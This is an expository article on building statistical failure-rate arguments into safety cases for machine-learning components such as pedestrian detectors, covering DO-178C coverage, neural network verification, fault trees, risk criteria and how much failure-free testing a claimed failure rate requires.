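# Statistical guarantees in safety cases for machine-learning components

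## Safety cases, exhaustive evidence and what changes with learned components

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In industries such as rail, aviation and medical devices, manufacturers and operators write safety cases to persuade a regulator or an independent assessor that a system may go into service. If the argument also covers other properties, such as security, engineers call it an assurance case. A safety case applies only to the use and environment it was written for, so a case for driving a car on paved roads does not support driving it over rough ground.

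More and more of these systems contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A neural network that detects obstacles is one example. The evidence that engineers usually offer for software does not fit these components well, so engineers have proposed arguing statistically that a component's failure rate is below a stated limit, with a stated level of confidence.

A safety case consists of a claim about the system, evidence (test results, analyses, records of how the developers worked), and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives the example of a radiotherapy machine that must not harm people. The developers narrow this goal to the claim that the radiation never exceeds a certain intensity. Their evidence is a mechanical interlock on the beam, with extensive tests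 of the interlock. They argue that the interlock caps the beam's intensity whatever the software commands, so a software fault cannot produce an excessive intensity. A reviewer can challenge any part of this case. For example, if a permitted intensity can still injure a patient who stays under the beam too long, the claim is too narrow, however good the interlock tests are.

Real cases contain far more claims than this, and engineers often draw them as diagrams. The best-known format is Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims ("goals") go in rectangles, the reasoning that splits a goal into smaller goals goes in parallelograms, and the evidence goes in circles at the bottom. A neat diagram can still contain a poor argument. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, complained in 2009 of charts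 that were yards long. He also warned that a top box reading "the aircraft is acceptably safe" tempts people to argue towards a conclusion they have already assumed.

### Three meanings of "exhaustive"

For conventional software, most of the evidence at the bottom of the diagram is meant to be exhaustive. Engineers have variously taken that to mean tracing every requirement, exercising every part of the code, or proving a property for every input.

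Aviation has the most developed rules for tracing and code coverage. Under DO-178C, the standard that US and European aviation regulators accept for airborne software, developers break the system's requirements down into software requirements, then link each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The links run in both directions. A requirement without a test is a gap, and so is code that no requirement explains, since it may do something nobody asked for.

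In structural coverage analysis, engineers run the tests they derived from the requirements and record which parts of the code those tests execute. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), the analysis either shows that the tests were adequate or gives engineers the data to refine them. The coverage required depends on the design assurance level (DAL), a scale of development rigour from A, where a failure may be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. *DO-178C Traceability*, a software developer's guide, lists the requirements by level. Level D needs no structural coverage. Level C needs tests that execute every statement, and level B needs tests that also take every decision both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change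 the outcome by itself. In an example from the tool vendor LDRA, MC/DC takes seven tests for a decision with six conditions, while trying every combination would take 64.

Proof is exhaustive in a stronger sense, because it covers every input in a defined set. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites the operating-system kernel seL4, about 8,700 lines of C, which has a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification on every input. That proof took years of expert work, and until recently few projects had the resources for anything like it.

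Safety cases for conventional software never relied on testing every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible input pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need some 10^22 years to try them all. If the program keeps state between calls, testers would also need to try every sequence of inputs. They also cannot infer results between tested points as they would for a physical structure. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that works for inputs of 9 and 10 may fail at 9.5.

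A further limit is that tracing, coverage and proof, however complete, only check software against what somebody wrote down. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy winds, aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, overran the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot died. The software blocked reverse thrust unless both the left and the right landing gear were compressed, and according to the National Research Council it met its specification flawlessly. A rule with two conditions needs only three tests for MC/DC (both gears compressed, only the left, only the right), and this rule would have passed them all. The assumption that an aircraft on the ground always compresses its gear was wrong. The Council therefore separates the requirement, which concerns the physical world, from the specification, which concerns signals at the software's edge. A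 safety case needs a defensible assumption about the environment to link the two.

### Why process evidence stood in for a failure rate

Much hardware fails at random as bearings wear and capacitors age, so engineers can run a thousand identical units, count the failures and state a failure rate in the safety case. Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning that they come from a design fault and recur whenever the same conditions recur. Running a thousand copies on the same inputs therefore gives no more information about how often the software fails than running one.

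A systematic failure still has a probability because the inputs vary by chance. Let F be the set of inputs on which a program fails, and let p(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen occasion of use, or demand, presents input x. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then the sum of p(x) over all x in F. Engineers call the distribution p the operational profile. The same code can have very different pfds in different places. For example, a controller that fails only below −20 °C has a pfd of 10^-7 where one demand in ten million comes at such a temperature, and 0.05 where one in twenty does.

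Such a probability was hard to measure. Some civil aircraft equipment had to have a failure probability below 10^-9 per hour, and a billion hours is more than 100,000 years of continuous running. Factory quality control did not solve the problem, because it uses a sample from a production line to draw conclusions about the rest of the line, and software teams rarely make the same thing twice. The National Research Council notes that even an organisation with an excellent process can produce a seriously flawed program.

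So the standards required what developers could deliver: a disciplined process, complete tracing, and coverage that gets stricter as the consequences of failure get worse. A respectable argument for this approach draws on the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who held that the main value of tests is that they expose weaknesses in the programmers' methods and skills. A good team that fails too many tests fixes how it works, which improves far more code than the lines that failed.

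Others thought the standards had avoided the question. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall their paraphrase of the position behind DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C: the software must have a very low failure probability, nobody can prove in practice that it does, and so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some people called this a caricature, but the underlying point is hard to dismiss. Reviews, coverage and proof aim to remove faults or show that there are none. If they go well, an assessor has some reason to think the software may be free of faults, but no direct evidence for a particular non-zero failure rate, such as 10^-9 failures per hour. The community that relies on IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, had not agreed on what reliability a developer may claim for following its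 recommended practices. Some certification schemes imply that their most demanding process yields less than one failure in a billion hours. The National Research Council wrote that such claims "have no scientific basis".

Some practitioners objected to numerical requirements because they believed that nobody can estimate probabilities for design faults and that asking for them invites self-delusion. Others agreed that nobody could demonstrate 10^-9, and concluded that DO-178B was right not to require it. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the two groups disagree about which practices make accidents rarer, which is itself a question about probabilities. That seems right, but it doesn't supply a failure probability, and the industry continued without one for conventional software.

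### Where this breaks for a neural network

Conventional software went into service without a measured failure rate but with full tracing and coverage. With a neural network, the tracing and coverage are lost too. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains how this happens. The steps are easiest to follow with a concrete example, such as a network that detects pedestrians in camera images.

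The change starts with the requirements. A conventional team writes down what the software shall do, in more and more detail, until a programmer can code it. The team building the detector collects images, has people mark the pedestrians, and trains the network until its outputs match the marks. The dataset is the detailed specification, since no document describes in words how a child half hidden by a parked car looks to a camera.

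The weights in a neural network can't be traced to individual requirements. One layer of a typical network computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W is a table of numbers called weights, and b is a list of offsets. Training sets the values of W and b. The multiplication code serves every requirement, but an engineer can't say which requirement a particular weight, out of several million, serves. An unexplained line of ordinary code is a warning sign, and developers can remove it, but every weight in a network is unexplained.

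Code coverage, the last form of evidence, fails most completely for neural networks. The code that runs a network is mostly loops of multiplications and additions, with hardly any branches that depend on what is in the image, so a single image runs practically all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. A network with random, untrained weights would score just as well. The choices that a programmer would have written as if-statements are now in the weights, which a coverage tool does not measure.

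Researchers have proposed coverage measures for neurons, including an adaptation of MC/DC, and 100% coverage is hard to reach on some of these. The measures may well help testers find strange behaviour. But when a branch in ordinary code is never executed, an engineer can conclude that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there, and no similar conclusion follows from an unexercised combination of neurons. Aviation's standards committees recognised the wider problem early. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* is a gap analysis, written to establish how and why the existing standards cannot be reliably used for machine learning.

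If the data specify the behaviour, someone has to define the conditions the data must represent. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). It covers the road types, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system may be used. Collins Aerospace described an ODD when it presented the US Federal Aviation Administration with a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. An ODD defines only which situations are allowed, so a failure-rate claim also needs an operational profile, which gives how often each of those situations occurs.

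### Where proof still works

Proof over all inputs carries over to neural networks better than tracing or coverage does. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function f, so one can try to prove that f(x) stays within a permitted set for every x in some range.

Suppose a toy network with two neurons computes y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), and the claim is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between 0 and 2. Bounding each neuron separately puts the first between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. A tighter bound comes from splitting the range at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on. Below that point y = x, and above it y = x − (x − 1) = 1. So y never exceeds 1, and checking two cases proves the claim for infinitely many inputs. Many verification tools work this way, bounding the output and splitting the problem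 wherever the bound is too loose. However, each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases.

The classic success is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons and only five inputs, which describe the state of the two aircraft. Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold over the entire range of inputs where the intruder is far away and much slower. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same networks and properties, now with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The small number of inputs helps, but it helps at least as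 much that each input has a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "far away and much slower" as a handful of inequalities.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later there were eleven teams and 30 sets, and the largest network had 138 million parameters. A verifier that two researchers had built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code took second place. Some of the problems come from real engineering, such as networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component, with properties of the form "given inputs in these ranges, the estimate lies in that range". Even so, Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem.

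Size is only part of the difficulty with networks that read images. Most proofs about them show only that a given picture keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. The competition's nearest thing to a pedestrian detector is a cut-down object detector that reads images 52 pixels square. Another set of problems involves a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Guarantees of this sort also reduce accuracy. One network trained to be provable labelled 83.54% of test images correctly, but a verifier could show for only 66.04% that the label was both correct and stable under changes of up to 2/255 of the pixel range. For another network of the same type, trained for changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.19% and 35.49%.

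One way to verify a more meaningful property is to put an image generator in front of the network. In one competition problem, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then checks that a second network estimates the distance correctly from the image over a range of settings. The proof covers every image the generator can draw from those settings, but it doesn't establish whether real cameras produce similar images.

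Anyone who cites such a proof in a safety case also has to account for rounding. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the computer in the vehicle rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues had to tighten their rules for checking counterexamples because of this, and they concede that borderline cases can still change with numerical details. The verifiers also have bugs, so the competition includes problems whose answers are known in advance.

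### Why cheap proofs do not define a pedestrian

Proving properties of ordinary software now takes far less effort than it did. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Work of this kind used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a modelled processor and operating system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, finds that people have moved from asking how to prove something about a system to asking what they can prove about it.

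A safety case for a vehicle can use such proofs for the conventional software around the learned component and for the code that runs the network. But an engineer can define "this program never crashes" entirely in terms of the machine, so a detector could satisfy that property on every possible image and still misclassify every pedestrian.

The statement to prove is missing. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the bottleneck, and they give an example of how an error there can go unnoticed. Researchers asked an AI tool to formalize the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45), and the tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step became provable and the checker could not flag it. A mathematician can at least spot this error, because everybody agrees on what the statement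 should have been.

For the detector, the statement to prove would be that the network reports a pedestrian for every array of pixels that shows one. The network's report is easy to formalise, but the statement also needs an exact rule for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, including one in fog, at dusk, behind a pram or in a costume. Nobody has such a rule, and a team that had one could use it instead of the network. More powerful provers do not help, because the statement cannot be written formally without the rule.

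People can, however, tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, so a team can sample situations from the ODD, have people label them, and count the detector's errors. This count may support the claim, at a stated confidence level, that under a stated operational profile the probability of a safety-related failure on a random demand is at most some limit. No finite count can support the stronger claim that the detector never misses a pedestrian. A failure is safety-related if the wrong output can contribute to a hazard. Missing a person ten metres ahead in the vehicle's path counts, for example, but missing one behind a fence on the far side of the road may not.

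## Setting a failure-rate target for the component

Some engineers reject the idea of a failure probability for software. Their objection also covers learned components, since a trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. Tudor (2015) wrote that software "either works [in the context of use] or it doesn't" in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Daniels and Tudor (2022) hold in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that the only honest reliability figure for a program is 1 or 0.

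They support this with two examples in which the chance of success changes from one run to the next, although the usual statistics assume that it stays the same. One program adds 1 to a 16-bit counter on every run and fails when the counter wraps round to zero. It works 65,535 times and is then certain to fail, so a tester who stopped just before that would have been very confident in it. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020, and failed the next day.

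The reply is that the software is fixed but the demands on it arrive at random, so its probability of failure on demand (pfd) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, addresses the counter example by specifying that a trial needs a known starting state, a triggering input, and an outcome that is either success or failure. A series of trials is a Bernoulli process if each one fails with the same probability, whatever happened in the others. The counter never builds up if the program clears its memory before each demand. Otherwise, the trials depend on each other and the Bernoulli model does not apply. In the leap-year example, the date is an input, and four years without a leap day are a poor sample of dates. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, call this sampling error a textbook mistake and no reason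 to give up statistics.

The objectors are right that the model has conditions that somebody must check. They accept that it may suit an interlock with no stored state. A network that classifies one image at a time is close to that case, closer than a lot of conventional software is. A system that tracks people from one image to the next stores state, so each trial has to be a whole encounter with a pedestrian.

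Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on a disciplined process. They point to nearly 30 years in which no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself a statistical argument, and that the evidence for it arrived only after an enormous amount of flying. The safety record also offers little support for a learned component, because much of the process behind it consists of tracing and coverage that cannot be achieved for a neural network. Learned components very probably still contain systematic faults after development, so Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues think it reasonable to estimate how often those faults will cause a failure in use (*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, 2022).

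### How much risk is acceptable

Setting a failure-rate target starts with deciding how much risk people should accept. Statistics cannot determine that, so safety engineers use risk acceptance criteria, most of which come from law or regulation.

British law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, this has meant that an operator must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. What ALARP requires changes with technology, which is useful in a fast-changing field, but it doesn't provide a fixed limit. A developer might do everything reasonably practicable and still have a sign recogniser that misses one stop sign in 200.

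Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) sets a limit by requiring that a new system not add significantly to the risk faced by the group of people with the lowest natural death rate. The resulting targets are strict, and a learned component may be unable to meet them.

A positive risk balance means that the new system is safer overall than what it replaces, including the human operators. French railway law similarly requires a new technical system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, but many learned components have no comparable technical system. Comparison with people often gives an easier target than MEM. For example, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk.

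The comparison needs data on human performance, though. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, wanted to compare an underwater inspection robot with human divers and remote operators, but found too few records of how well those people perform. An average can also hide differences between groups. A driverless bus could injure fewer people overall than human drivers do but more wheelchair users, so a developer should also make the comparison for particular groups.

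### Dividing the system target

The criterion gives a target for the whole system, such as injuries per hour of driving. To derive a target for the learned component, engineers first work out how its errors could cause harm. Dong and colleagues did this for their robot by asking what would happen if each data flow were late, missing or wrong. A wrong output from the object recogniser could make the robot navigate erratically and then hit the pipeline or cable it was inspecting.

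Engineers then put such chains of events into a fault tree, a diagram that runs from the unwanted event at the top down to the component failures that can cause it. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and their probabilities roughly add if they are small. An AND gate joins failures that must happen together, and their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. Engineers can calculate upwards from the components to the system, or downwards from the top event's limit to targets for the components.

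The failure rate assumed for a software component can change which part of a fault tree appears to dominate the risk. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives a small example in which the system fails if part C fails, or if a software component A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B has a failure rate of 10^-2 and C has a rate of 10^-5. Engineers sometimes give software an absurdly low figure, such as 10^-31. A and B together then contribute 10^-33, so C accounts for practically all the risk and any money for improvements goes to C. With a more defensible 10^-2 for the software, A and B together contribute 10^-4 and the total is 1.1 × 10^-4. Halving C's failure rate would then cut the total by less than 5%.

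Multiplying at an AND gate is the step most likely to go wrong. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) describes a real protection system with two software channels, either of which could do the job alone. Its engineers claimed pfds of 10^-4 and 10^-2 for the channels and multiplied them to get 10^-6. But in experiments, separately developed programs tended to fail together more often than independence predicts, because some demands are hard for everyone. Without any knowledge of the dependence, the engineers could claim only the pfd of the better channel, 10^-4. The paper also gives a formula for an assessor who is fairly sure that the channels do no worse than independent ones. With 10% doubt, the bound is 0.9 × 10^-6 + 0.1 × 10^-4, or about 1.1 × 10^-5, which is about 11 times the engineers' figure. The same caution applies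 to a camera and a laser scanner on one vehicle, since heavy rain can degrade both.

The tree also shows which wrong outputs to count, which depends on the hazard. Dong and colleagues mention a traffic-light classifier for which calling a red light green is dangerous, while calling a green light red mostly causes delay. Kläs and colleagues exclude wrong outputs that the component flags as doubtful, because the rest of the system can then respond safely. However, a detector that reports a pedestrian who isn't there can make a bus brake hard and throw standing passengers to the floor, so false alarms may need their own branch and target.

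### Choosing the unit

A probability of failure per demand suits a component that acts only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown system, while a failure rate per hour makes more sense for one that continuously controls a dangerous process. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) add the probability of completing a mission without failure, for systems whose missions have a natural length. They also suggest a failure rate per flight for flight controls, because the danger is concentrated at take-off and landing. Ten one-hour flights involve ten landings but one ten-hour flight involves only one, so the risks can differ greatly even when the failure rate per hour is the same.

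Machine-learning teams usually measure errors per image, but for the fault tree they have to count the encounters in which the detector fails. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and the detector misses a visible person in 1% of them. Someone who steps into the road may appear in 30 images before it is too late to brake. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all 30 would be 0.01^30, or 10^-60. If the 1% consisted entirely of people whom the detector never recognises, perhaps because of their clothing, the chance would be 1%. Successive images are strongly correlated, so the per-image rate does not determine the chance of missing someone for a whole encounter.

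### A worked example

Suppose a town wants to replace its human-driven shuttle buses with driverless ones (the numbers are invented). The human drivers injure a pedestrian once in 200,000 hours, a rate of 5 × 10^-6 per hour. The town wants a positive risk balance with some margin, so it sets the limit at a fifth of the human rate, 10^-6 per hour. In the fault tree, half of this limit goes to brakes, steering and conventional software. The other half, 5 × 10^-7 per hour, is for injuries that begin when the learned detector misses someone.

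A demand occurs when a pedestrian enters the bus's path and the bus must brake. The detector fails if it does not report the person in time for the bus to stop. The injury rate from such failures is

R = D × p × (1 − c) × h

where D is the number of demands per hour, p is the detector's pfd, c is the share of its misses that a separate laser scanner catches, and h is the share of the remaining misses that end in injury. Recordings of the route give two demands an hour. The engineers estimate that the scanner catches 99% of the misses, and that a quarter of the rest injure someone, since most people jump clear. So 5 × 10^-7 = 2 × p × 0.01 × 0.25, which gives p = 10^-4. The detector may fail on at most one demand in 10,000.

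This target depends heavily on c, the scanner's success rate on pedestrians that the detector has missed. It is easy to get c wrong by using the scanner's success rate on all pedestrians, which may well be 99%. If the missed pedestrians cluster in heavy rain and the scanner catches only 90% of them, the detector's target tightens to 10^-5. The target also depends on the demand rate, and a route past a school with 20 demands an hour would also require 10^-5. The safety case therefore has to support D, c and h with evidence, just as it supports p. The town must separately decide how confident it wants to be that the detector meets the target.

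### Targets in use

IEC 61508 sorts targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It has one scale for functions needed no more than once a year and another for those needed more often or continuously.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
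| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

The scales differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year, so they agree for a function with one demand a year. Using the wrong column is a serious mistake. The shuttle's detector, with a pfd of 10^-4, looks like SIL 3 in the low-demand column. But at two demands an hour, the detector on its own would fail 2 × 10^-4 times an hour, which is too often even for SIL 1. The detector and scanner together would fail 2 × 10^-6 times an hour, which is within the SIL 1 band.

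In civil aviation the best-known target is 10^-9 per hour for each catastrophic failure condition, meaning a failure that could destroy the aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this comes from allowing at most one accident in ten million hours from all systems and dividing that rate among an assumed 100 failure conditions. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about 3,300 hours a year, would accumulate 10^8 hours in 30 years, so the chance of seeing a given catastrophic condition in that time is about 0.1. Littlewood and Strigini thought this reasonable, given how many critical systems an aircraft has. If all 100 conditions occurred at their maximum permitted rate, the fleet could expect about ten such failures. Littlewood and Strigini also noted that the requirement, as it stood in 1993, excluded software faults. Some targets were stricter, such as 10^-12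 per hour for a safety-critical processor on urban trains.

Failure-rate targets for nuclear plants can be too ambitious to demonstrate. At Sizewell B in England, the operator claimed that a computer-based protection system and a hard-wired secondary system together had a pfd of 10^-7 for the most frequent faults. According to HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, a 2009 report by the British nuclear regulator, the claim for the computer system alone was 10^-4. (Littlewood and Strigini's letter gives the requirement for that system as a less demanding 10^-3.) For the UK EPR, a later reactor design, EDF and AREVA claimed 10^-9 for two computer-based systems together, with 10^-5 for one and 10^-4 for the other.

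The regulator judged these claims "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". Nuclear-sector guidance normally allows claims no better than 10^-4 for a computer-based system, and the same company had originally developed both platforms, which made it harder to argue that they would fail independently. EDF and AREVA could not just reduce the claims, because their own analysis showed that more credible figures would push the plant's estimated risk close to or beyond the regulator's limits. They proposed reducing the claims and adding a backup that did not use computers. Similarly, if developers of a learned component cannot demonstrate its target failure rate, adding a different kind of backup may let them set a less demanding target that they can demonstrate.

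### Meeting the number is not enough

A numerical target can also be too easy to meet. Kläs and colleagues imagine a warning that protects operators from a risk so small that nobody had provided one before. Even an unreliable warning is better than none, so the target could be very lax, and a carelessly built component might meet it. They therefore divide the safety case into two branches, one to show that the component meets its numerical target and another to show that the developers avoided and removed faults as far as reasonably practicable.

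Statistical testing supports the numerical branch, while the ALARP branch needs evidence of how the team chose its training data, compared designs and investigated errors. Suppose the shuttle's detector has a pfd of 5 × 10^-5, half its limit, and the engineers find that many of the remaining misses come from dirt on the lens. If a cheap lens washer would prevent most of them, the town has to fit it, even though the detector already meets the target.

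The ALARP branch is harder to judge for a learned component than for a brake, because engineers have little evidence about how much a given measure improves safety, and nobody knows what level of neuron coverage is enough. One workable rule is to keep applying a measure until further effort brings little improvement, and to record the results so that an assessor can check the decision to stop. Even rough failure estimates also help. Ashmore argues that a figure accurate to within a factor of ten is enough to show which part of a system most needs improving next.

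## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

The shuttle's detector may fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Suppose the engineers test it on demands sampled at random from the operational profile, and it handles every one correctly. They need to know how many such demands would support the claim at the confidence level the town has chosen.

### Tests without a failure

Let p be the limit on the pfd. A detector whose true pfd is exactly p handles one random demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A worse detector is even less likely to get through. For a confidence level C, the engineers choose n so that a detector at the limit or beyond it would pass with probability at most 1 − C:

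(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Now take logarithms and divide by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence the numerator is −2.996, and for small p the denominator is very close to −p. The test therefore needs about 3/p demands, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% it needs about 4.6/p. Conversely, n demands without a failure support an upper limit on p of about 3/n at 95% confidence.

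| Limit p | Failure-free demands at 95% | Failure-free demands at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 299 | 459 |
| 10^-3 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10^-4 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10^-5 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10^-6 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
| 10^-7 | 3.0 × 10^7 | 4.6 × 10^7 |
| 10^-8 | 3.0 × 10^8 | 4.6 × 10^8 |
| 10^-9 | 3.0 × 10^9 | 4.6 × 10^9 |

The shuttle's detector must handle 29,956 demands without a miss to support its claim at 95% confidence. With two demands an hour, that is about 15,000 hours of driving, or a little over three years for one bus running twelve hours a day. Demonstrating the injury limit of 5 × 10^-7 per hour directly would take six million hours without an injury. The component test is 400 times shorter only because it relies on the engineers' estimates of how many misses the scanner catches and how many of the rest injure someone.

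For a component that runs continuously, the chance of no failure in t hours at a constant failure rate λ is e^(−λt), so showing that rate with confidence C takes at least −ln(1 − C)/λ hours of testing without a failure. A rate of 10^-9 per hour at 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10^9 hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit. A thousand units running in parallel on different inputs would need 340 years. Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that the software will run for two hours. They are right about software in which a problem builds up as it runs, as in their example of a 16-bit counter. The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant, and engineers who pool hours from many units have to show that it does.

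A 95% confidence level means that at most 5% of detectors with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the particular detector tested meets the limit. If a company tested only bad detectors, a few would still pass, and all of those would be bad. Even specialists make this mistake. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) explains 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement. That is a Bayesian statement, which requires a prior belief about the software as well as the test result.

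### Tests with failures

A test that includes a few failures can still support the claim if it is longer. Suppose the engineers count k failures in n demands. The exact upper bound on the pfd, which statisticians name after Clopper and Pearson, is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 1 − C:

Σ (n choose i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = 1 − C, summed over i from 0 to k

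With k = 0 this reduces to the failure-free formula. When p is small, the Poisson distribution is an excellent approximation. Write m = np for the number of failures that a component exactly at the limit would produce on average, and solve

e^(−m) (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^k/k!) = 1 − C

With one failure and 95% confidence, m is 4.74, since e^(−4.74) × 5.74 is 0.05. The test then needs 4.74/p demands instead of 3.0/p. For p = 10^-3, the exact binomial calculation gives 4,742 demands.

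| Failures allowed | Demands at 95% | Demands at 99% | Chance that a component with a third of the allowed pfd passes at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 4.6/p | 37% |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 6.6/p | 53% |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 8.4/p | 65% |
| 5 | 10.5/p | 13.1/p | 86% |
| 10 | 17.0/p | 20.1/p | 97% |

The last column shows why a team might choose a longer test. A detector with a third of the allowed pfd meets the requirement, but in 3/p demands it will fail once on average, and the chance that it doesn't fail at all is e^(−1), or 37%. The failure-free test therefore rejects it nearly two times in three. To pass 95% of the time, a detector would need a pfd of about 1/58 of the limit. If the shuttle's engineers allow ten failures, they will almost certainly pass a detector with a third of the allowed pfd, but they need about 170,000 demands.

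The team has to fix the number of allowed failures before the test starts. Suppose it plans a failure-free test, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4.7/p demands, accepting the detector if there are no more failures. A detector exactly at the limit passes the first stage 5% of the time and passes the extended test another 2.6% of the time. The team would therefore accept it 7.6% of the time while reporting 95% confidence. Extending the test again after each further failure raises the chance of accepting it even more.

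The formula also assumes that the component stays the same throughout testing, but engineers who find a failure usually want to fix it, which changes the component. Daniels and Tudor point out that 10,000 hours with ten failures, all since fixed, are much weaker evidence than 10,000 hours with none, although neither program has a known defect at the end. They would restart the count after any change unless somebody can justify keeping the old data. Keeping it is hard to justify for a neural network, because retraining on the missed pedestrians can change weights throughout the network and alter its behaviour on demands it used to handle correctly.

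Reliability growth models use the history of failures and fixes, extrapolating from the lengthening gaps between failures. Littlewood and Strigini applied one in 1993 to a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the system's estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 time units. Total testing time rose faster, from 22 to 70 times that estimate. Frequent faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

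### Road mileage

The best-known application of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report in which Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously in six years.

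The figure of 275 million miles is the most favourable one. A fleet whose true death rate was 20% below the human rate would average 2.4 deaths over that distance, and would have only a 9% chance of having none. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet that was 20% better than human drivers would have to drive to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that it was better. The distance was 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. For a 5% improvement it was 215 billion miles, because a smaller improvement is harder to distinguish from none.

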